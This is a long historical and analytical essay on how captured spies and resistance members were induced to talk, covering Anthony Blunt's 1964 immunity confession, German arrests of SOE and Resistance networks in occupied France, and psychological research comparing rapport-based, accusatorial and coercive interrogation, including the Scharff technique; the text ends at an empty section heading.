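Before MI5 put this to Blunt, its officer Arthur Martin visited Cairncross, who had just taken a job teaching languages in Cleveland, Ohio. On 16 February 1964 Cairncross admitted spying from 1936 to 1951. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) summarises Martin's notes of the interview. Cairncross named James Klugmann, a Communist he had known at Cambridge, as his recruiter. He had worked alongside Maclean and Philby but said he had never suspected either of spying. Martin believed him,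 partly because he was "not a good liar".

Ten days later Martin interviewed Straight in Washington, and on 23 April he called on Blunt at his London flat. The National Archives' *The story of Anthony Blunt's confession* reproduces parts of Martin's report. Martin asked whether Blunt had told MI5 everything in his eleven interviews since 1951, and Blunt said he had. Martin then showed him a photograph of Straight and repeated Straight's story. Blunt called it "pure fantasy", though his right cheek was twitching. Martin offered an "absolute assurance" that nobody would take action against him if he told the truth. He also mentioned that Cairncross had confessed. Blunt asked for five minutes to wrestle with his conscience, got himself a drink, stood at the window and then began to talk.

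He said that Burgess had introduced him to a Russian handler called George before June 1937, and that during the war he had given the Russians all the information that came his way. Martin thought he was still holding something back, but decided to give him time to recover.

### The terms of the immunity

According to Thatcher, MI5 had seen three options. It could wait for better evidence, but almost thirteen years of inquiries had produced none. It could confront Blunt with Straight's information and offer nothing, but he had already denied everything eleven times and might use what he learned to warn others. The third option was to offer immunity, which the Attorney-General, Sir John Hobson, authorised on condition that Blunt confessed and cooperated with further inquiries.

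Thatcher told the Commons that the new information could not be used as evidence, but she did not explain why or name Straight. One likely reason is that Straight could describe an approach made to him in 1937 but could not testify that Blunt had passed secrets from MI5 during the war. Blunt's confession did not give the government a case against him either, because courts would not admit a confession obtained by a promise of immunity.

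MI5 also had little to check Blunt's account against. Philby and Maclean were in Moscow, Burgess had died there in August 1963, and Straight knew about his own recruitment but little about what Blunt did later. When Blunt's story conflicted with other evidence, he blamed his memory.

Some of what he said was plainly incomplete. He told Martin he had last met a Russian contact in the summer of 1951, but later admitted helping Philby reach the Russians after that. He also said he had played no part in arranging the 1951 escape. Yet according to the government's first public statement on the case, in Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, he admitted using his Russian contact to help with it.

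### The people Blunt named

Leo Long was the most important agent Blunt confirmed. Blunt had recruited him at Cambridge before the war. From 1940 to 1944 Long worked in MI14, the War Office section that analysed German military intentions, and passed information from its reports to Blunt for the Russians. Straight had already suggested Long's name, though he thought Blunt's approach to Long might have been sexual.

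Blunt gave up even this information in stages. At first he said he had tried to reactivate Long during the war and was sure he had failed. Ten days later he said they had met about once a month. He then offered to help MI5 by inviting Long to his flat. According to coldspur's *Astbury, Simon, Long and Blunt*, Blunt saw Long alone on 28 May, told him he had confessed, and telephoned Martin with a report. Martin did not question Long on his own until 8 June, which gave the two suspects eleven days to agree on a story.

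Long asked for immunity. MI5 refused, but told him that he was unlikely to be prosecuted if he cooperated, and he made a detailed confession. A court would probably have rejected the confession for the same reason as Blunt's. Thatcher defended the arrangement in a written answer in Hansard (1981), arguing that MI5 had "a good deal to gain and little to lose", since it had no other usable evidence. Long's part became public that November, when he gave a statement to the *Sunday Times*. The Attorney-General answered "No" when asked in the Commons whether he would prosecute Long for treason.

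Blunt's stories about two other Cambridge Communists, Brian Simon and Peter Astbury, were much harder to use. On 1 May 1964 he told Martin that in about 1943 Simon had tried to recruit Long on behalf of Astbury, who was working for the Soviet military attaché. On 20 May Blunt said that Simon's part was a "reconstruction" rather than a direct memory. Long first denied knowing about the episode, then remembered it vaguely but insisted that Simon had nothing to do with it.

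MI5 had better information on Astbury from its own microphones, which in June 1943 had recorded him at the Communist Party's headquarters saying that he had supplied information he believed went to the Soviet Embassy. But an officer who questioned him that December told him only that watchers had seen him enter the building. Astbury claimed that he had been looking for old college friends. As with Theodore Hall and the decrypted cables, investigators wanted to keep the source of their best evidence secret.

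### Whether Blunt confessed earlier

Coldspur's *The Hoax of the Blunt Confession (Part 2)* (2021) argues that the interview of 23 April was a performance. In this account, Blunt made a secret deal in late 1963 with Roger Hollis, the head of MI5, and Dick White, the head of MI6. They then restaged the confession for Martin, who knew nothing about the deal.

Some evidence supports this. Straight told American officials that he had confronted Blunt in London, apparently in the autumn of 1963. Martin later gave writers conflicting versions of the April interview, and his remark to Blunt that Cairncross had confessed "only a week or two ago" was wrong by about two months. coldspur's *The Hoax of the Blunt Confession (Part 1)* also quotes the memoirs of Stella Rimington, a later head of MI5, who wrote that Blunt had exposed Cairncross. If she was right, Blunt must have talked before February 1964.

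The released files support part of the argument. An MI5 officer acknowledged the news about Straight on 24 June 1963, and Blunt's file contains nothing more for that year. Thatcher's statement that the information arrived "early in 1964" was therefore misleading at best.

But the files also weaken the theory. Coldspur supposed that Hollis had shared Straight's news only with White, but a junior officer had received it in June. In early 1964 another officer noted that he had discussed it several times with Martin, the head of his section. The files also contain Martin's report of the confession, which coldspur had doubted existed, and papers on the negotiations with the Attorney-General. Coldspur now treats the preparations as part of the deception, but by that reasoning hardly any document could count against the theory.

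The other evidence has simpler explanations. Straight may have misdated a confrontation from around 19 May 1964, when he met Blunt and Martin. Rimington had interviewed Cairncross, who believed that Blunt had informed on him, so she may have been repeating his belief. Coldspur concedes that primary evidence for a 1963 deal is scarce. The official date is more likely to be right, but MI5's ten-month delay in putting Straight's account to Blunt still needs explaining.

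### Why one friend did not lead to the next

The Five were poorly compartmentalized. Cairncross's handler disappeared in 1938, and several months later Burgess, whom Cairncross knew socially, told him that he also worked for the Russians and would be taking over. Each man could then expose the other. But the group had some protection. Cairncross said he did not know about Maclean's or Philby's work for the Russians, and Dunton calls the term "spy ring" a misnomer because the men operated largely independently.

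Most of the Cambridge Five knew of several others but disclosed very little while it could still lead to an arrest. Harry Gold and David Greenglass talked once the FBI had them in custody or was about to arrest them, whereas Blunt was free to end an interview and go home.

Friendship also gave the spies reasons and ways to protect one another. The warning reached Maclean through friends before MI5 could question him. When Rees proposed to report what Burgess had said, Blunt went to see him and tried to talk him out of it.

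Some of these friendships extended into MI5. In early 1952, one officer regretted that Blunt's closeness to Guy Liddell, the deputy head, would probably hinder the inquiry. Courtenay Young, who interviewed Blunt in May 1956, had known him at Cambridge. When Blunt could not remember what he had done after the escape, Young and a colleague suggested dates and events. They may have hoped to help his memory, but they also showed him how much MI5 knew.

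Philby's job had allowed him to stop an even earlier exposure. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to defect and bring details of Soviet agents inside British intelligence, including Philby. Philby told the Russians, who abducted Volkov and executed him in Moscow.

Knowing a suspect's friends did not tell MI5 which of them were spies. Burgess's correspondence led it to a list of 63 members of the Apostles, a secret Cambridge discussion society, and it spent a great deal of time on them with little result. MI5 also had the name of one actual spy, Long, but did not see its importance. In August 1952 a source described Long as Blunt's protégé and said the two had been associated in a secret wartime department. That November, according to a note coldspur found in Astbury's file, MI5 interviewed Long about his Cambridge contemporaries. The officer investigating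 Blunt thought Long had been at Cambridge a little too late to be of special interest.

### Whether the bargain was worth it

The government gave up little chance of convictions by granting immunity, because it had no case to take to court. In return, MI5 got a definite answer about Blunt, confirmation of Long's spying, and descriptions of Soviet handlers and methods. It probably could not have got these by prosecuting, because charging Blunt on the evidence available in 1964 would have given him good reason to stay silent and a good chance of acquittal.

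The information would have been far more valuable in 1951, when Cairncross was still a civil servant, Long was an intelligence officer in occupied Germany, and Philby was within reach of the British police. By 1964 Long had been out of public service for twelve years, and Blunt had had no access to secrets since 1945. MI5 had considered offering Blunt immunity soon after Burgess and Maclean fled, according to coldspur's *An Anxious Summer for Rees & Blunt*. He might well have refused, because MI5 could then confront him only with Rees's recollection. By 1964 Martin had a witness willing to meet Blunt face to face.

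The deal also left MI5 with little leverage over Blunt. American plea agreements can make a spy's sentence depend on continued cooperation, but Blunt had no sentence to reduce. He could no longer refuse interviews, though, and he worried that a proven lie might cancel his immunity. Peter Wright, who took over the questioning, came to think Blunt was not keeping his side of the bargain. Blunt threatened to kill himself or defect if things went badly. Even if the government had withdrawn his immunity, it would have lacked the evidence to prosecute him.

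Officials gave up the chance to prosecute Blunt and also let him keep his knighthood and his post. In 1964 they advised the Queen's private secretary that the Queen should take no action if Blunt confessed, because dismissing him could alert his former handlers and other suspects. That reason for secrecy had become less convincing by 1972, when her private secretary told the head of MI5 that the Queen did not know and that telling her "would only add to her worries". The government told her in 1973 because Blunt was ill and it feared that newspapers would publish the story once he was dead and could not sue. She took the news "very calmly and without surprise". Christopher Andrew, MI5's official historian, writes that someone had already told her about Blunt in general terms.

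James Callaghan, Prime Minister from 1976 to 1979, objected to the "kid glove treatment" and wrote that an RAF corporal at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would not have been "so tenderly treated", according to papers described by the University of Salford (2017). A corporal would have been just as hard to convict on this evidence. But MI5 might have questioned him more roughly in the 1950s, and he would probably not have kept a job at the palace.

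### The count

Police arrested none of the seven people at the centre of the case. Burgess, Maclean and Philby fled, while Straight, Cairncross, Blunt and Long made admissions and never faced trial. Cairncross refused to return to Britain to make a statement under caution, which a court might have accepted as evidence.

No one was captured, so further arrests per captive cannot be calculated, but admissions can be counted instead. Philby, Straight, Blunt, Cairncross and Long all made admissions between January 1963 and June 1964, though Philby's was partial. Straight's led to Blunt's, and Blunt's led to Long's, so two of the five admissions resulted from earlier ones, or 0.4 per admission. Cairncross's is not counted as a result of another because MI5 had suspected him since finding his report in Burgess's flat.

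Blunt implicated twelve former associates, including Long, according to the BBC's *How Many More Skeletons* (1981). Thatcher told Parliament that the government had prosecuted 32 people since 1945 under the main espionage section of the Official Secrets Act (Hansard, 1981). She would not say how many others had admitted some involvement in spying without being prosecuted.

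## German arrests of Resistance and SOE networks in occupied France

German interrogators in occupied France could hold prisoners indefinitely, torture them and make promises they had no intention of keeping, whereas Anthony Blunt could end an MI5 interview and go home. The Germans broke up several large networks, making hundreds of arrests in one of them. The surviving evidence suggests that intercepted letters, carelessly shared addresses and a few prisoners who changed sides contributed more to this than torture did.

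Many of the people the Germans hunted belonged to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a secret service Britain set up in July 1940 to encourage sabotage and arm resistance groups in occupied countries. Foot's (1966) official history, *SOE in France*, reconstructs its work there from the service's own files. According to Murphy, who has studied the book's aftermath, it drew complaints and legal action, and officials refused to accept responsibility for its lack of personal testimony. To work out who had talked, Foot often had to rely on what German interrogators said after the war, when they had their own reasons to slant their accounts.

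Germany had three security services in occupied France, though people there might call any German security man "the Gestapo". The Abwehr was the intelligence service of the armed forces, the SD was the Nazi party's security service, and the Gestapo was the secret state police, whose job included arresting agents. Heinrich Himmler controlled the SD and the Gestapo, and from a captured agent's point of view they worked as one. The Abwehr was their rival until Himmler's organisation absorbed it in 1944. Foot thinks that before then a captive's fate might well have depended on whether the Abwehr or Himmler's services held him.

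### Mathilde Carré and Interallié

Roman Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer, ran the Interallié intelligence network from Paris and reported to London by radio. In the autumn of 1941, a captured member gave names and addresses to Hugo Bleicher, an Abwehr sergeant. Arrests in Cherbourg followed in November, and on the 17th the Abwehr caught Czerniawski and Mathilde Carré, who worked at the network's headquarters.

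Bleicher released Carré after a day. She moved in with him, went along on raids, and gave him the information he used to arrest most of her colleagues. By his account she named everyone immediately, though Foot warns that Bleicher exaggerated his own importance. Her freedom was an immediate reward for cooperating. It also made her more dangerous, because besides supplying addresses, as a prisoner could, she could meet people who did not know she had changed sides.

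One of them, Pierre de Vomécourt, ran a different network, SOE's Autogiro, and had lost contact with London that November when his radio operator disappeared. On 26 December he met Carré through her lawyer and asked her to send a message for him, which Bleicher read. Sharing a radio had linked de Vomécourt's network to one that the Abwehr already controlled.

Early in 1942 de Vomécourt found out that Carré was working for the Abwehr. Foot thinks he should have vanished at once. Instead he persuaded her to change sides again, and together they convinced the Abwehr to let them both leave for England, supposedly so that she could return with SOE's secrets. A British boat collected them in February. The British imprisoned her, and de Vomécourt parachuted back into France on 1 April with a new field name, Sylvain.

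De Vomécourt's new name, "Sylvain", protected him for about three weeks. Then a routine army check caught his messenger carrying a report signed with that name, and Bleicher recognised the handwriting. Bleicher first arrested de Vomécourt's deputy, who told him nothing. On 24 April he arrested Leon Wolters, a Belgian in whose flat de Vomécourt was living. Wolters, "more or less unwillingly", enabled Bleicher to catch de Vomécourt at a café the next day.

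Wolters had given up one man, and the Germans released him, believing they had frightened him into submission. He kept back information that may have been more valuable, and they never learned that his brother was a leading figure in the Belgian secret army or that Belgian resistance leaders often stayed at his flat.

### The collapse of Prosper

Francis Suttill, a barrister with an English father and a French mother, parachuted into France in October 1942 to build a network around Paris. The network became known by his field name, Prosper. Andrée Borrel, his courier, had arrived a week earlier, and Gilbert Norman, his radio operator, followed a month later. By June 1943 their contacts stretched from Nantes, near the Atlantic, to Sedan, near the Belgian border.

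Suttill's first contact, Germaine Tambour, came from Carte, an older network that the Germans had penetrated. Bleicher had arrested a Carte courier, André Marsac, and obtained about twenty addresses by posing as an anti-Nazi officer who could help him escape. In April 1943 the Germans arrested Tambour. By Foot's count, ten agents had been in touch with her, using her home or another flat in the same building for meetings and messages. Suttill then tried to buy her and her sister out of prison for a million francs, sending half of each banknote in advance. The Germans produced two elderly prostitutes instead of the sisters and asked for another half million.

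SOE taught its agents to meet only when their work required it, but Suttill, Norman and Borrel were almost inseparable, and most evenings they played cards with a second radio operator, Jack Agazarian. Agazarian had orders to avoid other networks, but when London withdrew him in June, he listed 24 field names for which he had transmitted, two of them belonging to the same man. London was partly to blame for this overlap because it had sent too few radio operators. In May, two Abwehr men posing as Dutch agents had found Norman, Borrel and the Agazarians at a poker game in a café. Nobody asked the men for a password, and Agazarian began arranging a flight to England for one of them.

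The main series of arrests began on 21 June at a checkpoint in Dhuizon, a village south of the Loire. Pierre Culioli, who ran a branch of Prosper, was driving to a railway station with the courier Yvonne Rudellat and two newly landed Canadians, Frank Pickersgill and John Macalister. The Germans detained the Canadians, then shot and captured Culioli and Rudellat as they tried to escape. In the car, the Germans found a parcel containing radio crystals for Norman and uncoded messages in English from London to several agents.

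Just after midnight on 24 June, German police arrested Norman, Borrel and their hosts at the flat where Norman was staying. Within three hours, police were waiting in Suttill's hotel room, and they arrested him there later that morning.

Suttill had only just moved to the hotel, and only Norman and Borrel should have known the address. Several Germans testified that Borrel never talked and that Norman said nothing useful for two days. Foot concludes that one of them had probably written the address down, or that someone had followed Suttill. According to the Apple Books page *PROSPER*, which summarises a book by Suttill's son, the Gestapo found addresses in the car and false identity papers in an apartment. The Gestapo could have used either without a confession.

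Jean Worms, who ran another branch, met fellow organisers on 30 June to discuss security. The next day the Germans arrested him and Suttill's deputy, Armel Guerne, at the black-market restaurant where Worms still ate regularly. At about the same time, Germans visited George Darling, Suttill's organiser in eastern Normandy, who took them for colleagues and led them to an arms store. When he realised his mistake he opened fire, and they shot him.

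On 19 July Norman came with three Germans to the home of Borrel's brother-in-law, Robert Arend, and asked for a radio set the family was keeping. Arend's father thought the Germans had taken bribes and were now working for the Allies. He gave them drinks and told them that his son was dodging forced labour. The Germans took Robert away, and he ended up in Buchenwald concentration camp.

### Did Norman and Suttill make a pact?

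Guerne, who reached London in May 1944, reported a pact with the SD. Prosper's leaders would order their subordinates to reveal their arms stores, and in return the Germans would execute nobody except the leaders. Norman spread word of the pact and always claimed that Suttill had approved it.

Josef Kieffer, the SD officer in charge of the case, swore in 1947 that Suttill did not want to make a statement but that Norman "made a very full statement". Foot doubts Kieffer because he also named Borrel as a source, and nobody else has accused her. But Josef Goetz, the SD's radio specialist, also called Norman "quite helpful", especially because later prisoners were affected by seeing him on good terms with his captors.

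Some evidence counts in Norman's favour. He apparently knew where Worms had his headquarters, yet the Germans never raided it. He later tried to escape, and the Germans wounded him. The SD was using captured radios to deceive London, and Norman sent a message under its control without the check that would have shown he was free. London told him to be more careful next time. Goetz said this reply finally persuaded Norman to cooperate.

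Arend's experience makes it very likely that Norman helped the SD. It is less certain that he had a formal agreement with them. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Timeline of SOE's Prosper Network*, Kieffer told Vera Atkins, SOE's former intelligence officer, that Norman had "helped a lot" but did not confirm a pact with either Norman or Suttill. Foot found no direct evidence that Suttill consented to one, only a second-hand account from an SD interpreter who may have been shielding someone else.

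If the SD made the promise, it did not keep it, and many of Prosper's followers died in the camps. A prisoner might have believed the promise because the SD could already find some of these people, and surrendering a few guns may have looked like a way to save their lives. That August the SD arrested Charles Grover-Williams, a racing driver who ran a small neighbouring network, and Foot presumes that it tried the same approach on him. It found only one of his arms stores, in the stables of the house where it had caught him.

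### Henri Déricourt and the theory of a British betrayal

Henri Déricourt, a French pilot, organised SOE's secret landings around Paris. Agents gave him reports to put on the planes to London, many poorly coded or not coded at all. The Gestapo read much of this mail, and Foot thinks Déricourt probably agreed to it. Coldspur's *The 'Prosper' Disaster*, which is sceptical of the official account, states more firmly that Déricourt gave the Germans mail to copy, a claim that both sceptics and defenders of that account would probably accept. Kieffer said he kept the copies in his safe and made very good use of them when questioning Suttill.

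Whether Déricourt caused the June arrests is harder to establish. Bleicher and the SD interpreter, Ernst Vogt, attributed the main arrests to the mail, but another SD man said Déricourt had no direct part in them. The parcel in Culioli's car better explains the timing of the arrests, while the mail helps explain how the Germans could question their prisoners so effectively. Goetz showed Culioli the addresses of two agents who were still free, and Culioli's captured colleague knew neither address.

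Some writers argue that the British deliberately sacrificed Prosper to make Germany expect an invasion of France in 1943 and pay less attention to Sicily. Suttill returned from London that June with orders for his network to stand by, apparently believing that the Allies were about to land. Foot attributes this to a misunderstanding and writes that nobody used SOE's work in France for deception.

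Suttill's son, Francis J. Suttill, reached the same conclusion from newly released records. His sources include Culioli's file from a French military court. He argues that the network could not have fallen as part of a deception plan and that nobody in Britain influenced the speed of the arrests. The dispute continues, and Coldspur's *The Fall of PROSPER* discusses a book by Patrick Marnham that suggests connections between this collapse and the death of the Resistance leader Jean Moulin. The younger Suttill has an interest in how people remember his father, but Prosper's own lapses and the events at Dhuizon are enough to explain the arrests without a plot in London.

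### Jean Moulin at Caluire

On the day of the arrests at Dhuizon, the Germans also raided a doctor's house in Caluire, a suburb of Lyon, and arrested about a dozen Resistance leaders gathering for a meeting. One of them was Moulin, General de Gaulle's representative in France, who had just brought the main movements together in a National Council of the Resistance. Klaus Barbie, head of the Lyon Gestapo, had him tortured so badly that he died on 8 July. Foot writes that he died "without saying a word".

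How the Germans learned of the meeting is still disputed. Suspicion fell on René Hardy, a Resistance member whom they had arrested two weeks earlier and who escaped during the raid. French courts acquitted him twice.

Moulin's radio operators, secretaries and couriers carried on working after his arrest, and one of the secretaries reported the disaster to London. This supports the claim that he kept silent. His silence protected his staff, but they lacked the knowledge to take over his job because he had handled most of the work himself, partly for security, and had trained nobody to replace him.

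A young officer called Serreules took over. The Germans arrested him in September, and he talked his way free under interrogation but left his identity card behind. The card led them to his flat, where they found four months of uncoded radio traffic and a list of fourteen proposed members for a new council. These papers led to many more arrests.

### What made captives talk

The effect of torture is difficult to isolate because the same interrogators used several methods on the same people. According to a colleague, they questioned Suttill for three days without letting him eat, drink, sleep or sit down. They also broke his arm. Agazarian returned to Paris in July to help investigate the collapse. The Germans arrested and tortured him after he visited a suspect address, but he told them nothing.

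Foot thinks that Suttill and Norman stayed resolute under beatings but that psychological pressure wore them down. However, Maurice Southgate, an SOE organiser who survived Buchenwald, reported that the Germans sometimes extracted a radio operator's true security check after torture, though it could take them another week. They could test the check by sending a message and seeing how London replied. These cases do not establish how well torture works in general, particularly because several of the main witnesses were the interrogators.

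German interrogators usually combined threats with promises. Carré could expect severe punishment if she refused Bleicher and immediate freedom if she helped him. *The Spy Who Betrayed* (Perrin, 2026) presents her as choosing to save herself rather than her comrades. The Prosper pact, if it existed, was different because it offered Norman and Suttill nothing for themselves.

The SD also made great use of its detailed knowledge of SOE's training and headquarters, which presumably came in large part from agents the Germans had captured in the Netherlands. Interrogators used this knowledge to suggest that there was a traitor in London, and many prisoners believed them. Foot points out that hardly anyone thought of the obvious reply, which was to ask why people who knew so much needed to ask questions. Vogt overplayed the trick when he told one captive that he had dined the previous night with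 an SOE officer who had actually left France three months before.

Harry Peulevé, another SOE organiser, suspected that his interrogators were bluffing about a traitor. He convinced them that he was only a radio operator who had lived in isolation, and they never discovered that he had commanded more than 3,000 armed men.

Some captives needed less persuasion. Foot thinks that some were relieved to talk after months of secrecy, and that others gave away information because they could not bear to seem unimportant.

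### Holding out for a day or two

Accounts of the Resistance often describe a rule that a captive should stay silent for 24 or 48 hours, after which he could assume that his colleagues had moved. In Foot's summary of what SOE taught at its Beaulieu training school, a captured agent should stay silent, with no time limit, and the people he might expose should flee. His silence achieves little unless they do, and to flee they have to hear about the arrest, believe that it endangers them, and have somewhere to go.

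Norman's two days of silence seem to have helped some people, though warnings, caution and luck also mattered. Suttill had appointments on 24 and 25 June with three other organisers, and all three stayed free. Claude de Baissac found nobody at the meeting place and rashly went to Borrel's flat, where the concierge warned him that the Germans were upstairs. Colleagues told France Antelme about Suttill's arrest, and he changed his lodgings that night. Michael Trotobas made inquiries before turning up.

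The Arends were still at home with the radio set 25 days after Norman's arrest. A trained agent with false papers and spare money can move overnight, but this is much harder for a family with a house, jobs and elderly parents, and Prosper depended on hundreds of people in such families.

The results varied widely in two other cases. After the Germans caught Zembsch-Schreve, who ran an SOE escape line, his friends reached his flat before the Germans did and removed a coded list of all his contacts. Wolters held out for a day at most before Bleicher caught de Vomécourt. Such cases do not establish a success rate. Even when people got away, it is often unclear whether the captive had given them time by holding out or the Germans had simply been slow.

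The Vic escape line, which smuggled people from France to Spain, relied less on anyone staying silent. Its couriers did not know where their passengers had come from or where they would go next, and it changed its safe houses every three months whether or not anything had gone wrong. A German posing as a Dutch agent travelled down part of the line in November 1943. In January 1944 the Germans arrested ten of its helpers, none of whom told them anything useful. The line already had replacement houses in Paris and a new courier ready, and it kept running almost without a pause.

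Foot concedes that a sabotage network could not have worked if its members were as isolated from one another as Vic's, but he thinks even a quarter of Vic's precautions would have saved many of Prosper's branches. Prosper's communist groups dealt with Suttill through couriers and cut-outs and kept the locations of their arms secret, and they survived intact.

### The counts

Estimates of how many people Carré betrayed in Interallié range from dozens, according to Perrin's publisher, to more than 100, according to a description of David Tremain's *Double Agent Victoire* on the Topping Books website. In April 1942, Bleicher arrested de Vomécourt, at least five other members of his network and several of their French friends. De Vomécourt persuaded a court martial to treat nearly all the captured Autogiro agents as prisoners of war, and they survived. They made up almost a quarter of the agents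 from SOE's main French section who survived German capture.

Foot calls 400 a conservative estimate of the Prosper arrests and notes that others have put the figure as high as 1,500. He attributes these arrests to the supposed pact, so his estimate may not include everyone the Germans caught through the mail or by other means. WW2 Today's *'Secret War'*, an extract from a book on SOE, puts the loss at twelve SOE agents, but official casualty figures appear to have omitted French helpers who had never been to England. The summary of the younger Suttill's book places more than eighty deaths within three months, which cannot be right for all of them. The Germans executed Borrel in July 1944 and Norman that September. They killed Agazarian and Suttill in March 1945, according to Perrin's *SOE Agent Profiles*.

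The Germans caught about a dozen people at Caluire. Hardy escaped at once. Lucie Aubrac, more than six months pregnant, later helped rescue her husband Raymond from a Gestapo lorry.

An average number of further arrests per captive would be especially misleading for Prosper. If Norman's help led to even half of the 400 arrests Foot reports, he accounted for 200, while Borrel, who knew many of the same people, apparently accounted for none.

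## What the evidence shows about rapport and coercion in interrogation

Interrogators in occupied France combined torture, promises and bluff, so the cases from there don't show the effect of each. Psychologists have since tried to study such methods separately, by questioning volunteers about invented secrets and analysing recordings of real police interviews. Their results favour patient, friendly questioning, but most of the studies compare it with blunter or more hostile conversation rather than with force. Evidence about force comes largely from a few disputed cases. One of the best documented is the CIA's questioning of Hassan Ghul about Osama bin Laden's courier.

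### Three ways to get past silence

Suppose police have arrested Ben, the depot photographer in the invented network, and he refuses to discuss his courier, Marta.

An interviewer who uses rapport tries to build a working relationship in which Ben can decide to talk. She explains what will happen to him, asks open questions, listens to the answers and does not punish him for refusing. Ben probably has reasons to stay silent and reasons to talk, such as resentment of his handler or worry about his family. The interviewer draws out his reasons for talking instead of arguing with him. Once he has given a full account, she can still challenge it, for example by showing him a photograph that contradicts it and asking him to explain.

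In accusatorial questioning, the interrogator assumes that Ben is guilty and tries to get him to confess. She tells him that the evidence is overwhelming and interrupts his denials. Then she suggests an excuse, perhaps that Viktor tricked him. These tactics make denial seem hopeless and the consequences of admitting guilt seem lighter than they are. Some interrogators also lie about the evidence. The best-known version is the Reid technique, which many American police officers have learned.

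Coercive questioning makes silence painful or frightening and offers relief in return for answers. The interrogator may hurt Ben, keep him awake or threaten his family. From 2002 the CIA used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in small boxes. According to PBS's *What the CIA Did to Its Detainees*, 39 men underwent them. In her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Senator Dianne Feinstein concluded that CIA detainees were tortured "under any common meaning of the term".

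Accusation can become coercion, since the threat of a long sentence is frightening too. An interrogator can also build rapport with a suspect who is under pressure. William Skardon used no force on Klaus Fuchs, but Fuchs knew he might go to prison.

### Where false names come from

Coercion can encourage a captive to lie when he doesn't know the answer. Ben has never learned Marta's surname, but an interrogator who thinks he is hiding it will treat "I don't know" as resistance and keep up the pressure. If Ben offers a neighbour's name, the pressure may stop while police check it, which teaches him that a plausible lie brings relief. If he did know the surname, he could use the same lie to protect her.

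In March 2003 the CIA judged that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, had become more cooperative under questioning. He described two people as serious threats, and the agency detained them. He later admitted that he had made up the accusations, and both went free. The CIA (2013) defended the detentions in its response to the Senate study, arguing that the information had looked credible at the time. That is a reasonable defence of the officers who acted on it, but it also shows that a coerced lie can be hard to recognise.

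By September 2005, CIA analysts were warning that detainees might be inventing "fictitious characters" to distract the agency from bin Laden's real couriers. One possible example was Abd al Khaliq Jan, whom the senior al-Qaeda figure Abu Faraj al-Libi had named as his go-between with bin Laden. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, no other CIA reporting supported this claim, and the agency's records indicate that Abu Faraj fabricated information about the man.

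Accusatorial questioning can produce a false name without inflicting pain. Suppose the interrogator believes that Carl's sister drove the group to the depots, and tells Ben that a camera recorded her car. Ben may decide that agreeing will end the interview and earn him credit for cooperating. The police now have a name that seems to come from an insider, although they supplied it themselves.

Some evidence about how denials collapse comes from criminal cases with disputed or false confessions. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes how Pearse and Gudjonsson coded 39 tactics in five-minute segments of recordings from 18 serious cases. The tactics fell into three groups, which interrogators typically combined: intimidation, robust challenge and manipulation. Manipulation included offering inducements, playing down the suspect's responsibility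 and suggesting what might have happened. Because the researchers chose cases in which the confession was already in doubt, the study cannot be used to estimate how often such tactics produce false confessions.

Rapport can also produce false information. Ben may guess because he wants to please an interviewer he likes, or repeat a name she has let slip. He may also lie in a friendly conversation. Harry Gold cooperated willingly with the FBI but still gave it a false account of his last meetings with a Russian. But rapport removes one reason to invent a name, because Ben can admit that he doesn't know without suffering for it.

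Experiments on false confessions cover only part of this problem. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (2024), a systematic review, includes only studies in which mock suspects were accused of wrongdoing and researchers scripted at least part of the interrogation. Scripting makes the methods easier to compare but less like a real interview, where the questioner improvises. The experiments also measure whether suspects confess to something themselves, so they do not show whether people are more or less willing to name a friend or a stranger than to incriminate themselves.

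### Hanns Scharff's method in the laboratory

Hanns Scharff interrogated captured Allied airmen for the German air force. *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* (Luke, 2020) describes him as remarkably effective at collecting intelligence through a friendly approach. Scharff studied each prisoner's file beforehand and talked as if he already knew nearly everything.

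In an often-told story, Scharff wanted to know why some American tracer bullets left white smoke. Instead of asking, he remarked to a pilot that American factories must be running short of a chemical. The pilot, probably thinking he was correcting a trivial mistake, told him that the white smoke warned pilots they were low on ammunition.

Researchers divide the method into five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, asks few questions or none, and begins by recounting much of what he already knows. He makes claims for the source to confirm or deny. When the source says something new, the interviewer treats it as familiar or unimportant, so that the source does not notice its value.

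Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz (2015), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, reported the first scientific test. Experiments of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Participants learn a fixed set of facts about a planned terrorist attack.
2. They play a source who is willing to help a little, and try to reveal neither too much nor too little.
3. An interviewer uses either Scharff's tactics or the Direct Approach, a standard mixture of open and specific questions.
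4. Researchers count the facts that were new to the interviewer, then ask participants how much new information they think they gave away.

Suppose a participant knows 30 facts and the interviewer opens by reciting eight of them. The participant then mentions 14 facts, five of which the interviewer has just recited, so the score is nine new facts. If she believes she revealed only five, she has underestimated by four. A real captive who makes this mistake has less reason to be more careful in the next interview or to warn colleagues that they are in danger.

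*Eliciting human intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Simon Oleszkiewicz, found that people interviewed with Scharff's tactics consistently underestimated how much they had revealed. They also had more trouble working out what the interviewer wanted to know.

Later experiments varied the situation. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz) used telephone interviews with 90 participants to compare two versions of the confirm-or-deny tactic with direct questions. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman), 66 students were told to expect more than one interview. Repeated interviews are closer to real practice, because handlers and police usually talk to a source many times.

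In the experiment most relevant to a rollup, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman divided 180 participants into groups of three and interviewed each member alone (*Eliciting information from small cells of sources*). They report that Scharff's tactics had consistently outperformed other techniques in earlier research, but here drew out only as much information as the approach they were compared with. The advantage found with single sources may therefore not carry over to a captured cell, whose members know many of the same things.

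These experiments compare two legal and fairly polite methods, since the Direct Approach is also civil. They help an interviewer choose between the two, but they don't test force.

### Recordings and recollections of real interviews

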